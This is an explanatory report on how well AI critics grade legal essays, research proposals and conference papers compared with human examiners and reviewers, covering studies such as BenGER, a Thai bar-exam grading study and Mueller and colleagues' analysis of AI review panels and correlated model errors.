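In transcripts of the *TASTE* discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More care would remove many of these disagreements. An experiment could settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty, which no experiment will settle.

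The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, including discussion (150 minutes for every 15). A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models had reasoned only briefly and without web search. Both humans and models might do better with more time, which could change the gap between them.

### Grading legal essays

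Legal essays have marking schemes, but examiners still give the same essay widely different marks. In a German study by Hufeld (2024), 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested whether a critic could grade solutions to German legal cases as well as a human reviewer. Of the 45 solutions, 15 were written by people, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Three blind reviewers marked each one out of 100. The critic, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same ten-part marking scheme. It also had an expert's reference solution, so the results don't show how well it would grade without one.

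On average, the critic's marks were 0.01 points below the reviewers', but marks that were too high cancelled marks that were too low. On a typical solution, the critic was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' mean. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and the highest and lowest of their three marks were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' marks follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the mean of the first three. So the critic was at least as close to the panel as another reviewer would probably have been.

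The critic did worse on solutions written by models, which are what critics mostly have to judge. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' mean over the whole set and 0.64 on the model-written solutions. There were only 15 of those, so the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the drop may be chance. However, Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the critic could replace a reviewer by checking which of the two was closer to the other reviewers. The critic matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones. Five other critics also did worse on the model-written solutions, though they graded the same 15.

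The critic and the reviewers tended to disagree about answers that reached their conclusion in a different way from the reference solution, so the reference may be one cause of the disagreement.

### What a rubric can settle

A rubric is a list of specific criteria, usually with points for each. Suppose a rule on theft applies only if the taker meant to keep the property. The overall quality of an essay on a stolen bicycle is a matter of judgement, but a critic can check whether the essay names a fact showing that the taker meant to keep the bicycle, and anyone who doubts the verdict can look for the passage. The rubric in *BenGER* follows the structure of a German case solution, in which the writer states a rule, defines its elements, applies each one to the facts and draws a conclusion. Some leading models wrote more than 2,000 words but got no more than half marks for applying the rule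 and for depth, so length alone was not enough for a high score.

Giving models the researchers' rubric also raised accuracy on *TASTE* for all five models in that experiment, from 46% to 60% for Fable 5 but only from 58% to 59% for Kimi K3. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues proposed training models on rubric scores in fields where no program can check the answer. The checklists that Dash and colleagues used helped mainly with the weaker critic. A program could check every requirement on them, so their experiment doesn't show how well checklists work when the criteria call for judgement.

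A rubric can't settle cases that its writers didn't provide for. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 exam answers. All the graders had the official regulation and a reference answer. On ten answers, the examiners and models gave similar marks. The examiners disagreed on the second of the exam's three questions, where some candidates reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the section that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for this omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

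Of the 26 models, 22 marked these answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three were in between, and one came close to the strict examiner but didn't consistently mark in that range. As a result, the members of a panel of three leading models agreed with each other much more (0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than the three examiners did (0.36). Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose the critic that agrees best with a human panel will get one that follows the majority on such questions. One strict examiner is weak evidence of a wider school of opinion, but the models' agreement clearly didn't show that the question had only one defensible answer.

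The weights in a rubric are judgements too. Suppose proposal A scores 5 for importance and 2 for feasibility, while proposal B scores 3 and 5. If importance has a weight of *w* and feasibility 1 − *w*, A's total is 2 + 3*w* and B's is 5 − 2*w*, so A wins only if *w* is above 0.6. Two experts who agree on every score can therefore choose different proposals because they weight importance differently. A rubric also gives no credit for a merit that nobody thought to list, which is a particular problem for original research.

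### Nine AI systems and a rejected paper

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* described a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Nine AI systems that read reviews of the paper written by other AI systems all recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most of them recommended rejecting it.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,404 submissions to six conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different developers reviewed each paper, and the researchers compared them with the human record of the independent reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion and the final decision. All nine systems went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when deciding from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when deciding from human reviews.

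This comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decisions on them. A system that follows those reviews will agree with the decisions more often, whether or not the decisions were right.

The conference's decision is also a weak standard for any single paper. In 2014 the conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated another large conference, ICLR, using reviewers' first-round ratings. With 32% of papers accepted, new reviewers would have accepted only 53.6% of the papers accepted in 2025. The two sets of reviewers would therefore have disagreed on about 30% of all papers (2 × 0.32 × 0.464). The simulation leaves out what reviewers learn from the authors' replies, and it defines a paper's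 quality as whatever its reviewers' ratings have in common, so even its "correct" list is a consensus of reviewers.

Better papers are more likely to be accepted, so a conference's decisions on many papers carry some information about quality. But nine AI systems disagreeing with a conference about a single paper doesn't show that the systems were wrong. Randomness in the decisions also limits how well any critic can score against them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that, at realistic acceptance rates, only one AI method predicted ICLR's decisions more accurately than rejecting every paper, and only by 0.3 points. These poor results are due partly to the critics and partly to the unpredictability of the decisions.

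The study's other results are better evidence of a problem with AI panels. All eight AI reviews combined still omitted 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those weaknesses a second human panel would miss, and it excludes valid concerns that only the models raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

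People can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. In 2021 NeurIPS repeated its experiment of giving the same papers to two committees, this time with 882 papers. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the way reviewers usually change their scores after authors reply, but without adding any new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more but selected worse papers.

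### Another human as the standard

Since people disagree so much, it may be fairer to test whether a critic agrees with an expert as well as another expert would than to expect it to match a particular expert's verdict. By this standard, AI critics often do well. Mueller and colleagues found that individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans' did. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a similar result for an AI reviewer developed at Stanford.

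This standard is harder to apply now that reviewers use AI. A detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares reviews by three models with the conference's own reviews of 300 papers. The models gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but missed finer distinctions among the papers. Some of the agreement in a comparison like this may be with reviews that AI wrote.

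King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had rated unusually highly. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that some of the comparisons used ChatGPT to judge the reviews, and models tend to make similar judgments. Li adds that other comparisons used former editors, who hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

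A paper's authors know it best, but they benefit from mild reviews. Li describes a trial at the conference AAAI-26, which added AI reviews to about 23,000 papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. Their main complaints about the AI reviews were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length. In a smaller study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

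Even if one model is as good as one human reviewer, eight models may be much worse than eight people, because models can share mistakes. Suppose papers' true quality has a variance of 1 and each human reviewer's score adds an independent error with a variance of 3. Two reviewers' scores then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Suppose a model's error also has a variance of 3, but 1 of that comes from mistakes that all models share. A model's score still has a correlation of 0.25 with a human reviewer's, so a test of one model against one person would show no difference.

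As with Kohli's panel of nine models, averaging reduces only the errors that reviewers don't share. Suppose each reviewer's error has a variance of 3. People's errors are independent, but 1 of the 3 is shared by all the models. Averaging eight people reduces the variance to 3/8, or 0.375. Averaging eight models reduces it to 1 + 2/8, or 1.25, which makes them as accurate as 2.4 people (3/1.25). No number of models could be more accurate than three people, because the shared variance of 1 would remain. Adding a ninth model makes the panel as accurate as about 2.5 people, while adding one person instead, with the best weighting, makes it as accurate as 3.4. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, eight models scored papers about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.
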